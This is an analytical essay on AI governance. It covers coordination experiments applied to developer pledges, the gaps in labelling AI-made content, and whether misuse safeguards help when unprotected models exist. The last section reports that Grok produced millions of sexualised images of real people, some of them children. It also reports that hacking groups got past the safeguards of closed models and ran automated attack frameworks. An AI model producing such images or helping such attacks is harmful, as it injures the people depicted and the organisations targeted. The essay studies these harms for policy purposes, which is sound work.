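The cost of effort also matters. An extra unit of effort is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else will match it exceeds the unit's cost divided by the gain. That ratio was 50% in the original game. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) describes a two-player version by Goeree and Holt in which it was either 10% or 90%. Players coordinated well at the highest effort level when the ratio was 10%, but chose the lowest level about half the time when it was 90%, so even pairs can fail to reach high effort.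 *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game* (Myung and Romero, 2013) also found that effort falls as its cost rises.

### What restores high effort

Promises can help a great deal, even when nothing enforces them. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* reports an experiment in Vienna with groups of ten. Each player had 20 tokens, and everyone in the group lost €15 unless all ten contributed at least 15 tokens. Without communication, 3 groups in 10 succeeded. Before a second round, each player told everyone how much they intended to contribute and what total they proposed for the group, and 9 groups in 10 succeeded. Players were more likely to keep a promise when others had promised something similar.

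Promises helped much less when nobody knew how much was enough. If the required contribution could be anything from 10 to 20, promises raised the average chance of success only from 2% to 15%. Most players were still generous, and the most common contribution was 15 in both versions. But 5% of players gave nothing, and 40% of the groups contained somebody who gave less than 10, which made failure certain. Even with a narrow range of 14 to 16, the chance of success after promises was only 46%. Under the sum rule, the same uncertainty made no significant difference, because generous players could make up for the others.

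The form of communication also matters. In an earlier study that Cartwright and colleagues describe, an appeal read out by one player helped pairs but not groups of ten. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment* (Avoyan and Ramos, 2023), players talked while gradually committing to what they said, which worked better than non-binding talk. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (Deck and Nikiforakis, 2012), almost all groups reached the best outcome when players could watch everyone's choices in real time, but players who could watch only their immediate neighbours did no better than those who saw nothing.

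Letting a leader choose first is a less reliable remedy. Cartwright and colleagues had groups of four play ten rounds with the original payoffs, and in some games one player chose publicly before the rest. Of the groups whose minimum fell to 1, 37 had a leader, and 12 of these later recovered to a minimum of 5 or more. None of the groups without a leader did. All 12 recoveries followed a leader's choice of 6 or 7.

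Leaders often did not choose that high, perhaps because doing so could benefit the group while gaining the leader little or nothing. Leaders picked at random who chose 7 earned 0.64 on average, less than the certain 0.70 from choosing 1. Volunteers who chose 7 earned 0.82, but their followers earned 0.95. Overall, volunteers did no better than leaders picked at random.

Another approach is to start with a pair, which can usually coordinate, and add people slowly. Weber did this until each group had 12 members. Five groups that started with 12 all fell to a minimum of 1. In nine groups that grew slowly, newcomers could see the earlier results. Five of these nine held a minimum of 3 or more for at least two rounds at full size, and three of those five held 7. Three more groups grew just as slowly, but newcomers couldn't see the earlier results, and all three had fallen to 1 by the time they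 reached eight members. Showing newcomers the earlier results therefore seems to matter at least as much as growing slowly, though three groups is a small sample.

People also tend to expand groups too quickly. In a related experiment, Weber let four players act as managers and decide when to add members. All four did so too quickly, and the minimum fell. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 members with minimums of 6 and 7.

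Another approach is to increase the stakes gradually rather than the size of the group. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) had each player contribute either a fixed amount or nothing, with a reward only if everyone contributed. When the required amount rose in small steps, 61.1% of groups succeeded at the highest level by the final round, compared with 33.3% when the amount started low and then jumped, and 16.7% when it was high from the start. When players then moved into new groups, those from the gradual version were initially 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute than the others, but they became less willing when their contributions went unrewarded.

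Money can also help a group recover after it has failed. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) set up "firms" of four employees and paid a bonus that depended on the lowest effort among them. The initial bonus was so small that an employee who worked ten hours harder would gain only 10 units if everyone else did the same, and lose 50 if anyone didn't. In most firms, the lowest effort ended up at zero.

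Increasing the bonus raised effort, and a small increase worked as well as a large one. Effort mostly stayed up after the experimenters later cut the bonus. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase was mainly a signal for everyone to raise their effort together. But a real change in the payoffs seems necessary, since stopping the game and announcing the same bonus again did not help.

### From students to AI developers

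Each player in these games earns most when everyone chooses 7, and a player who chooses 1 does so because they doubt that everyone else will choose a higher number. An AI developer may have a different reason to stay out of a pledge, such as releasing a model sooner than its rivals by skipping an expensive precaution.

Suppose one player in the original game received an extra 70 cents for choosing 1. That player would earn $1.40 by choosing 1 and at most $1.30 by choosing the highest number. Promises from the others, a good leader or slow growth would not change this player's choice, because they work by making people more confident in one another. Only a change in the payoffs would help. The experiments are therefore useful for understanding a developer that would take a precaution if it trusted its rivals to do the same, but they provide very little evidence about one that profits from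 refusing.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and 80% of the six-player groups in Weber's table fell to the lowest effort. The similar group size is worrying if the developers are the doubtful kind. But the players in those groups could not talk, whereas the heads of AI companies meet and make public promises. However, a company's safety work is much harder to observe than a number on a screen. The result from Deck and Nikiforakis suggests that being able to check only some rivals may not reassure developers much.

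The Vienna experiment is the closest to a voluntary pledge, and its results support pledges that specify a definite level. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own risk thresholds, so a signatory could not tell from the text how much the others would do. More exact wording could fix that, but companies would still not know how much precaution is enough to prevent a disaster. Most of the Vienna groups failed because of this kind of uncertainty.

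The Frontier Model Forum, which started with four companies and added others later, roughly resembles Weber's growing groups. The comparison holds only if newcomers can see whether the founders kept their promises. In the laboratory, newcomers saw the lowest effort in every earlier round, and the founders could not make it look better than it was.

Companies also differ from students playing for a few dollars. A company decides through managers, directors and investors, who may disagree about the risk, and it could lose far more than a student could by being the only one to take an expensive precaution. Students can also recover from a bad round, which costs each of them less than a dollar or so and is followed by another within minutes. Developers may not get another chance after a serious accident, so remedies that work only after a group has failed, such as the bonus, may come too late.

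## Why does labelling AI-made content fail if some generators do not take part?

A mark on an image is good evidence that AI made it, but some generators never add one, so a missing mark is much weaker evidence that a person made the image. People who want to deceive can choose those generators, so a few holdouts can make labelling ineffective against deliberate fakes. Labelling still has other uses when only some generators take part.

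Since the White House commitments of 2023, developers have relied mainly on two methods of marking content, signed metadata and watermarks.

### Signed metadata and watermarks

Metadata is information that a file holds alongside the picture, such as the date it was taken. Ordinary metadata is easy to change, but the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a metadata standard that makes any changes detectable.

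Goedecke, in *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, explains how AI-made images are labelled. When ChatGPT makes an image, it adds a statement saying so to the file, together with a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. OpenAI then signs the statement with a private key, a secret number that only OpenAI holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone copies the statement onto a different picture, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

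The viewer also needs to know whose signature it is. Software that checks the signature therefore looks for a certificate that leads back to C2PA's official trust list, which contained only 26 certificates in mid-2026. Cameras can sign photographs in the same way. When someone edits the photograph, a program such as Photoshop keeps the camera's statement and adds its own, so the file can carry a history of the picture.

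Google's system, SynthID, puts a watermark in the image itself, in a pattern that people cannot see but software can read, as heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* describes. SynthID also marks sound and video. For text, it steers the model's choice of words to form a pattern, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI has adopted SynthID for its own images, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia as partners.

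Metadata can hold a lot of detail, including the name of the generator and the time, but it often disappears when people share a file. A watermark holds much less but usually stays in the picture, although heavy compression or editing can weaken it. According to heise online, if a watermark contains a unique identifier, it may be possible to restore missing metadata.

### From the generator to the viewer

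Suppose someone uses a photo app to make a picture of a flooded town and posts it on a social network. Another user will see a label only if the app, or the model behind it, marks the picture, and the network keeps the mark, recognises its format and displays a label.

If labelling takes four steps and each works nine times in ten, independently of the others, viewers see a label on about 66% of AI-made pictures. If any step never happens, they see no labels. A generator that does not take part leaves only its own pictures unlabelled, but a network that does not take part removes the labels from every generator's pictures on its service.

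Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested the first step on 50 widely used image generators. Ten ran on their provider's own model, ten were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and 30 were apps and websites from the top results in Apple's App Store and Google Search. The researchers made at least two images with each generator, one of a PhD student and one that was plainly a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read each provider's documentation, inspected the code where they could, and ran the images through the available detection tools.

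The study found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 generators, or 38%. Twelve used metadata and eight used watermarks, including Google's Gemini, which used both. Five of the 19 marked only some of their images, and excluding them leaves 14 generators, or 28%.

Visible labels were rarer. Nine generators (18%) put one on the deepfake, but five of these let users remove it, for instance by paying for a subscription. The other four (8%) applied a label that users could not remove. The abstract of the later journal version, *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026), gives the figure as 18%, which matches the count of all nine, including the five with removable labels.

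Eight of the ten companies with their own model marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 generators. Many of those 40 ran on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both developers use watermarks in some of their models, but the researchers could not find these watermarks in many of the apps built on those models.

The 38% is a share of generators, not of images. The large companies were much more likely to add marks, so the share of AI-made images that were marked was probably higher. The researchers may also have missed watermarks that companies had not disclosed. Even so, anyone who wanted an unmarked image had about thirty popular generators to choose from.

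Some companies have a commercial reason to stay out of labelling schemes. Customers often want pictures that show no sign of AI, and Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that visible labels on every image could drive users to companies that ignore the rules. Invisible marks should drive away fewer users, because most will never notice them.

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested five platforms that had promised to label AI-made content. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only content from its own tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

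Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Share of AI-made content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. IPTC (2026), which sets a widely used metadata standard for news photographs, traced many of the remaining failures to mismatched formats. Meta's generator wrote a plain tag into its files. OpenAI and Google put an equivalent tag inside signed C2PA metadata, but they used different versions of the C2PA standard. LinkedIn read the C2PA metadata and ignored the plain tag, so it recognised all content from OpenAI and Google but none from Meta. Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google. Both platforms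 scored 67%, which is consistent with recognising content from two of the three generators. Instagram seemed to look only for the plain tag.

A platform may also read a mark without telling anyone. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

These failures involved only companies that had made commitments. All five platforms had promised to label AI-made content, and the companies behind all three generators had promised ways to identify it. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its generator did not appear to add C2PA metadata. IPTC recommends that generators add both kinds of tag, which would solve much of the problem even before every platform can read every format.

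Someone who sees no label can try to check the picture with a detector, a tool that looks for a company's marks. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports an August 2026 test that the publication ran with the human rights organisation WITNESS. They chose thirteen companies with large audiences, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Midjourney, and carried out 243 tests. Seven did not appear to have a public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator.

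The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that the detectors from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok work only on content from their own company's tools. A viewer may therefore have to try several to check one picture. Even if none finds anything, the picture could still be AI-made, because it may come from a company that has no detector or adds no marks.

### What a missing mark tells a viewer

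When only some AI generators mark their images, viewers can still conclude that a marked picture came from AI, but they cannot assume that an unmarked one did not. A valid signature from OpenAI shows that OpenAI's tool made or altered the picture, even if no other generator marks its images. It does not show that the picture is misleading, since someone may have used AI only to remove a stranger from the background.

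When some generators do not label their images, viewers cannot safely conclude that an unmarked image came from a person. Suppose AI made 200 of every 1,000 images online, and 90% of the 200 carry a mark that viewers can read. That leaves 820 unmarked images, of which 20 are AI-made, so an unmarked image has a 2.4% chance of being AI-made. If only 38% of the AI-made images carry a mark, 124 of the 924 unmarked images are AI-made, or 13.4%. Without any marks the figure would be 20%, so marking 38% of AI-made images reduces the chance that an unmarked image is AI-made by only about a third.

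In general, if a is the share of all images that AI made and m is the share of those that carry a mark, the chance that an unmarked image is AI-made is:

a(1 − m) / (a(1 − m) + 1 − a)

The same amount of marking is worth less when AI makes more of what people see.

| AI-made images that carry a mark | Chance if AI makes 20% of images | Chance if AI makes 50% of images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% |
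| 38% | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Labelling becomes less reliable if people switch to generators that don't mark their images. If 90% of AI-made images carry a mark at first, and a tenth of those are then made with non-marking generators instead, the marked share falls to 81%. The chance that an unmarked image is AI-made rises from 2.4% to 4.5%.

These figures overstate the protection against deception because they are averages over all AI-made images, including harmless ones, and deceivers do not choose their generators at random. Suppose 10 of the 200 AI-made images are meant to deceive, and 90% of the 200 are marked. If all 10 come from generators that add no marks, they are all among the 820 unmarked images. The chance that an unmarked image is a deceptive fake is then 1.2%, compared with 1% for any image before marking began.

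Labelling leaves viewers slightly worse off here, because it identifies the harmless AI-made images and leaves the harmful ones unlabelled among the photographs. The greater danger is that people come to trust unlabelled pictures more because they see labels everywhere else. Maurice Jakesch, a social scientist cited by IPTC, warned that incomplete labelling could have unexpected consequences for trust online.

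But some deceivers are careless. If half of the ten deceivers use a popular generator that adds marks, only five of the deceptive images are unmarked, and the chance falls to 0.6%. Labelling therefore protects people from careless deception even when some generators do not take part. Against a deceiver who looks for a generator that doesn't add marks, labelling comes close to following the minimum rule.

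### What partial labelling can still do

Many people who post AI-made pictures don't mean to fool anyone. Confusion starts when a joke or an illustration later reaches someone who doesn't know where it came from. A mark that stays with the picture can prevent this. The total benefit is the sum of what each generator contributes by marking its pictures, so a generator that refuses to take part removes only its own share.

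Marks also help developers recognise AI-made images and leave them out of their training data. Models can get worse when they learn from too much AI-made material, a problem researchers call model collapse. Developers will miss a holdout's unmarked images, but removing some AI output is still better than removing none.

Marks help companies filter their training data, which gives them a reason to add marks and weakens the temptation to free ride. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that such motives explain why large companies prefer invisible marks. Of the ten companies with their own model, eight added machine-readable marks but only two added visible labels. Machine-readable marks are enough for filtering, whereas visible labels mainly help the public and may annoy customers.

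Signed metadata can also help people prove that a real photograph is real. Goedecke argues that signing only AI-made images is pointless, since a deceiver can present an unsigned image as a photograph. For signatures to work, nearly every camera would have to sign its photographs and every social network would have to keep the metadata, so that a missing signature would be rare and suspicious.

According to Goedecke, Google's Pixel 10 was the only phone that signed photographs by default in mid-2026, and the iPhone did not sign them at all. FotoForensics, a site where people upload images for analysis, reported receiving about a dozen images with C2PA metadata a week, or roughly 600 of the 900,000 images it handles each year. Nearly all of them were AI-made. The site's users choose what to upload, so this is not a random sample, but the share with metadata is under 0.1%. C2PA metadata also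 adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which makes storage expensive for a large social network.

If almost every camera signed its photographs, it would matter much less that some generators don't label their images, because viewers could look for the camera's signature instead. They would then depend on camera makers and platforms, which are easier to identify than the makers of every image app. But people would continue for years to use older cameras that don't sign photographs.

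Goedecke's word "pointless" is too strong for the period before then. A newspaper that signs its photograph of a protest can show where the photograph came from, even if no other newspaper does the same. This helps when somebody dismisses a real picture as AI-made, which Indicator lists among the problems labels must contend with. The signature is strong evidence but not proof, since Goedecke expects skilled people to find ways to misuse the keys inside cameras.

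### What the law has changed, and whom it misses

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems in the EU to ensure that the images, sound, video and text those systems produce carry machine-readable marks. Marking was previously a voluntary commitment. A company that breaches the requirement can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

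This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market before then had until 2 December to comply, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. EBU gives the August date, while Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the December date for older systems. The Indicator tests all took place before the December deadline, so they do not show how well companies now comply.

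In the EU, the company that provides a generator must add a machine-readable mark to its output. Organisations that use the generator to publish deepfakes, or to publish text on matters of public interest without proper human review, must add a visible label. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists several exceptions to the marking duty, including source code, translations, captions and edits that leave the meaning unchanged. EBU's claim that the EU requires a label on all AI-made or modified content is therefore too broad.

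Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) set out one way to comply in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They concluded that no single method was good enough for most content, so signatories add both signed metadata and a watermark to images, sound and video. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none. Signatories must also provide a detector that is free for most users.

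The European Commission (2026) lists 103 organisations that had signed the part of the code on marking by 18 November 2026. They include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI or ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

These companies have not joined the code, but Article 50 still applies to their systems in the EU. The European Commission says that companies outside the code must show that their own methods are adequate, and that national authorities will judge them case by case. A company outside the code may still mark its content. ByteDance's detector looks for C2PA metadata and watermarks in content from its own tools. The evidence on xAI is mixed. Rijsbosch and colleagues found metadata in its images that showed their AI origin, while the Future of Life Institute found no marks in late 2025.

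The law still leaves gaps. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* points out that Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as apps and websites, and not to the models inside them. A developer that only publishes an image model's weights therefore has no duty to build in a watermark. The duty falls on whoever turns the model into an app, even a free one. The code only encourages model developers to add watermarks, although Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that marking would work best at the model level. When someone runs a downloaded model at home, there may be no company to add the mark.

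Labels can also be lost on platforms. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage, but do not require, signatories that run a social network or search engine to preserve metadata. Even if a generator complies fully, the people its users share content with may therefore see no label.

Regulators may also struggle to enforce the Act against the maker of a small app on another continent, even though it covers foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU. Of the 40 generators outside Hugging Face that Rijsbosch and colleagues studied, only three came from a provider in an EU country. Poland's enforcement office, which opened on 28 October 2026, was the first national one in the EU, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The site also reported that the EU was still drafting common technical standards for marking and detection when the December deadline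 passed.

California's AI Transparency Act, which also took effect on 2 August 2026, requires only providers with at least a million users to offer a public detector, so someone who wants to avoid the detector can use a smaller generator.

China requires platforms to take a step that the European code leaves optional. Since September 2025, they have had to review and label AI content, according to Indicator. China's 2025 national standard also requires labels on AI-made text, images, sound, video and virtual environments. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the standard specifies where each label must appear and what it must contain, including the size of written labels and the speed of spoken ones.

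If a generator does not mark its output, even a platform with a duty to label AI content has to look for other traces of AI. In summer 2026, Nvidia released a detector that looks for statistical patterns in video and does not need a watermark. It could in principle recognise videos from generators that do not take part, but the EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version. Bontcheva and colleagues judged that such methods were not yet mature enough to meet the requirements of Article 50.

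## Do safeguards against misuse help if another model lacks them?

A safeguard on one model still prevents some misuse when another model lacks it, because some people who are refused don't look for an alternative, and the alternative may be less capable. The safeguard works best against people who act on impulse. It mainly delays determined people until an unprotected model can do the same things.

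Safeguards against misuse are meant to keep people from getting harmful help at all, whereas a label only tells viewers where a picture came from. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict its strongest cyber and biology capabilities to vetted users, or block sexual images of real people, but these measures cover only its own models.

### What happens when people switch

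Suppose people make 100 attempts to misuse AI, 80 on models whose safeguards block 90% of attempts and 20 on an unprotected model that blocks none. The safeguards block 72 attempts and the other 28 succeed. If people then repeat half of the blocked attempts on an equally capable unprotected model, the number of successes rises to 64. If they repeat all of them, it rises to 100, the same as if no model had safeguards.

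The unprotected model may be less capable, however. If q is the share of attempts that succeed on it, and d is the share of blocked attempts that people repeat there, the number of successes is:

8 + 20q + 72dq

| Success rate on the unprotected model | Nobody switches | Half switch | All switch | No safeguards anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 18 | 36 | 54 | 90 |
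| 25% | 13 | 22 | 31 | 85 |

Even if every blocked user switches to another model, there are 54 successes instead of 90 if that model works only half the time. On average, each blocked attempt prevents 1 − dq successes, where d is the share of blocked users who switch and q is the other model's success rate relative to the first. Blocking therefore prevents no successes only when everyone switches and the other model is just as good.

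Under the same formula, adding safeguards to the unprotected model can prevent more misuse than strengthening those on protected models. Suppose again that half switch to an equally capable model. If the protected models stopped 99% of attempts instead of 90%, successes would fall only from 64 to about 60. If the unprotected model's developer adopted the 90% safeguard instead, and no other unprotected model existed, only 10 attempts would succeed.

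How many people switch depends on how hard the unprotected model is to use. Running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes expertise, so their misuse will probably be concentrated among well-resourced actors, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). But this barrier falls with time, because models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Users also don't always have to remove safeguards themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to thousands of open-weight text models that people have already altered to remove them.

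Users also have to know that the alternative exists, and its price affects whether they switch. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked hackers preferred DeepSeek's models for their high capability, low running costs and comparatively weak restrictions on cyber tasks, according to BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026). The same hackers used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Code when those were useful. They seem to have chosen a model for each task, so users who switch to a less restricted model may later switch back.

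An unprotected model can also make protected models easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to find flaws in closed models by studying a similar open-weight model, which the closed models' providers are less likely to notice. The 90% in the example could therefore fall even if the protected models stayed the same.

### How many months a safeguard buys

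When a closed model can do something that no other model can, a user blocked by its safeguards has no equally capable alternative. A safeguard on the strongest model therefore helps most in the months before an unprotected model matches its capabilities.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks in simulated networks. The best open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had released in June. On the short tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5,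 which was almost seven months older.

AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them and the simulated networks have no active defenders.

Other estimates are similar. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. It found the model's overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in overall ability between January and May 2026. In October, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber ability, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

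Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test questions used. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of questions and found a lag of four to six months on public sets but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, which would make the models look better than they are. If so, the shorter estimates understate how long an unprotected model takes to catch up in practice.

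Open-weight models' lag can also change after a sudden advance. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would match them between August and November 2026. But AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps.

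A few months can make a large difference if defenders use them. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fix 150 a month. A model without safeguards released four months later could still find 400 of those flaws, but by seven months defenders would have fixed them all.

Anthropic tried to use the interval in roughly this way. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious flaws, including some in major operating systems and web browsers. Through Project Glasswing, it worked with software companies and security agencies to prepare for such models (New Zealand's NCSC, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*). By November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel's developers had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces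 ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI can also help defenders make systems harder to attack and detect intruders sooner, and AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* recommends both uses.

Finding a flaw early is not enough to protect users if they get the fix late. In an October 2026 study, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the update reached users. Fixing everything quickly can also cause problems. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, mentions outages in the United States that appear to have come partly from the rush to install fixes.

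The interval is less useful against other kinds of misuse. AISI's estimate covers only hacking, so it is of little use for biology, where defences such as vaccines and better screening of gene orders often take longer to prepare than a software fix. Even a long interval doesn't help people who appear in fake sexual images, because they have nothing to fix in advance.

The model that ends the interval may come from a developer that signed the commitments. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. Yet CAISI found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those on the American models used for comparison. A pledge can therefore cover a developer whose model is still an easy alternative for people whom other developers have blocked.

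### The Grok images

The clearest case of a popular model without an effective safeguard involved sexual images of real people. xAI had recently given its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature built into the social network X. SpaceDaily's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that users could alter photographs of real people with a simple text request.

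The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, studied images that Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December 2025. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images made in that period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. Applied to all 4.6 million, that share gives about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. The Decoder also reports a lower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

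CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. It based this estimate on only about 100 such images in its sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The total does not show how many people had their images altered against their will. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine consent. It also counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualized. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million as non-consensual, which the count does not support.

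Other companies' safeguards could stop people from making such images with those companies' models, but not with Grok. CCDH counted only Grok's images, so its figures don't show how many images the other companies' safeguards prevented. Each image can harm the person in it, so every refusal by another company's model helps unless the user then makes the image with Grok.

Displacement from models with safeguards may not explain most of the 3 million images. Many users probably never tried another model, because Grok was built into a social network they already used. Grok also required no skill, and it posted its results where other users could see them and learn what it could do. A less convenient tool with the same abilities would probably have produced far fewer images, even without safeguards.

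After a public outcry, the company itself limited the feature on X to paying users on 8–9 January and restricted it further on 14 January. Several countries also banned Grok. The separate Grok app reportedly still produced such images after the restrictions on X, so users blocked there could switch without leaving xAI's products. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but these deal with severe risks such as large-scale attacks and did not prevent this harm.

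### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software built by others to test defences, which directs a model through the many steps of an attack. According to Johnson, NCSC officials said these frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", now let attackers work quickly, persistently and cheaply. The resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models, which run on their developers' own servers, so the NCSC was describing misuse of both open and closed models.

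The timing suggests that the frameworks mattered at least as much as the models. Capable open-weight models were available well before September, but Artex, the framework attracting the most attention, appeared only in August. Its developer withdrew it after attackers abused it, but copies continued to spread, as the FBI warned in an alert (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Artex can work with any large language model, so an attacker can choose the cheapest or least restricted one.

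A group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China used Artex with a DeepSeek model to target more than 200 organisations. The group broke into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), but it did not necessarily get into every organisation it targeted.

Attackers also got past the safeguards of closed models. CrowdStrike examined four other groups that were active between May and August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports that these groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models.

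If protected models stop only half of the 80 attempts in the earlier example, 60 of the 100 succeed even when nobody switches. If half of the blocked attempts then move to an equally capable unprotected model, the total rises to 80. Switching adds less damage than before because fewer attackers need to switch.

The four groups could have used DeepSeek's models for everything, but they didn't. Claude may have been so much better that it was worth getting past its safeguards, in which case stronger safeguards would have hindered them. Or the safeguards may have been so weak that the groups had no reason to switch. CrowdStrike's finding fits both explanations.

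The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It also said the frameworks gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. AI mainly let them carry out more attacks, faster and at lower cost. TeamT5 likewise found that the Chinese groups it followed had more than doubled their activity after adopting DeepSeek's models.

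The size of the overall rise is less clear. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some security companies were turning clients away and blamed AI for the extra work, but others disagreed. The NCSC's explanation also groups open models with frameworks and resellers, so it does not show how many attacks a safeguard on the open models would have prevented.

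### Is a safeguard pointless once an alternative exists?

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. One argument against safeguards is that once a capable unprotected model exists, another model's refusals prevent no misuse because attackers use the unprotected model instead, while legitimate users, such as security researchers, lose a useful tool. In the example, this is correct if every blocked user switches to an equally capable model.

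But people differ in how readily they switch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, and that highly motivated attackers are the main concern. Suppose that of the 72 blocked attempts, 60 come from impulsive people, who switch a tenth of the time, and 12 come from determined people, who always switch. Then 18 of the blocked attempts eventually succeed, and the safeguard prevents the other 54.

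How much that helps depends on the harm. If people are trying to make sexual images, 54 fewer images is a large benefit. If they are trying to build a weapon that could kill thousands, the 12 determined people matter most, and the safeguard has stopped none of them.

The evidence that safeguards protect against impulsive misuse is better than the evidence that they protect against unskilled attackers. The number of Grok images suggests that many people will misuse a tool that is readily available. In cyberattacks, a lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle, since attackers no longer need the skill once someone else has built it into software. The FBI said that Artex let people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex attacks, and two of CrowdStrike's four groups showed less skill but still broke into several targets.

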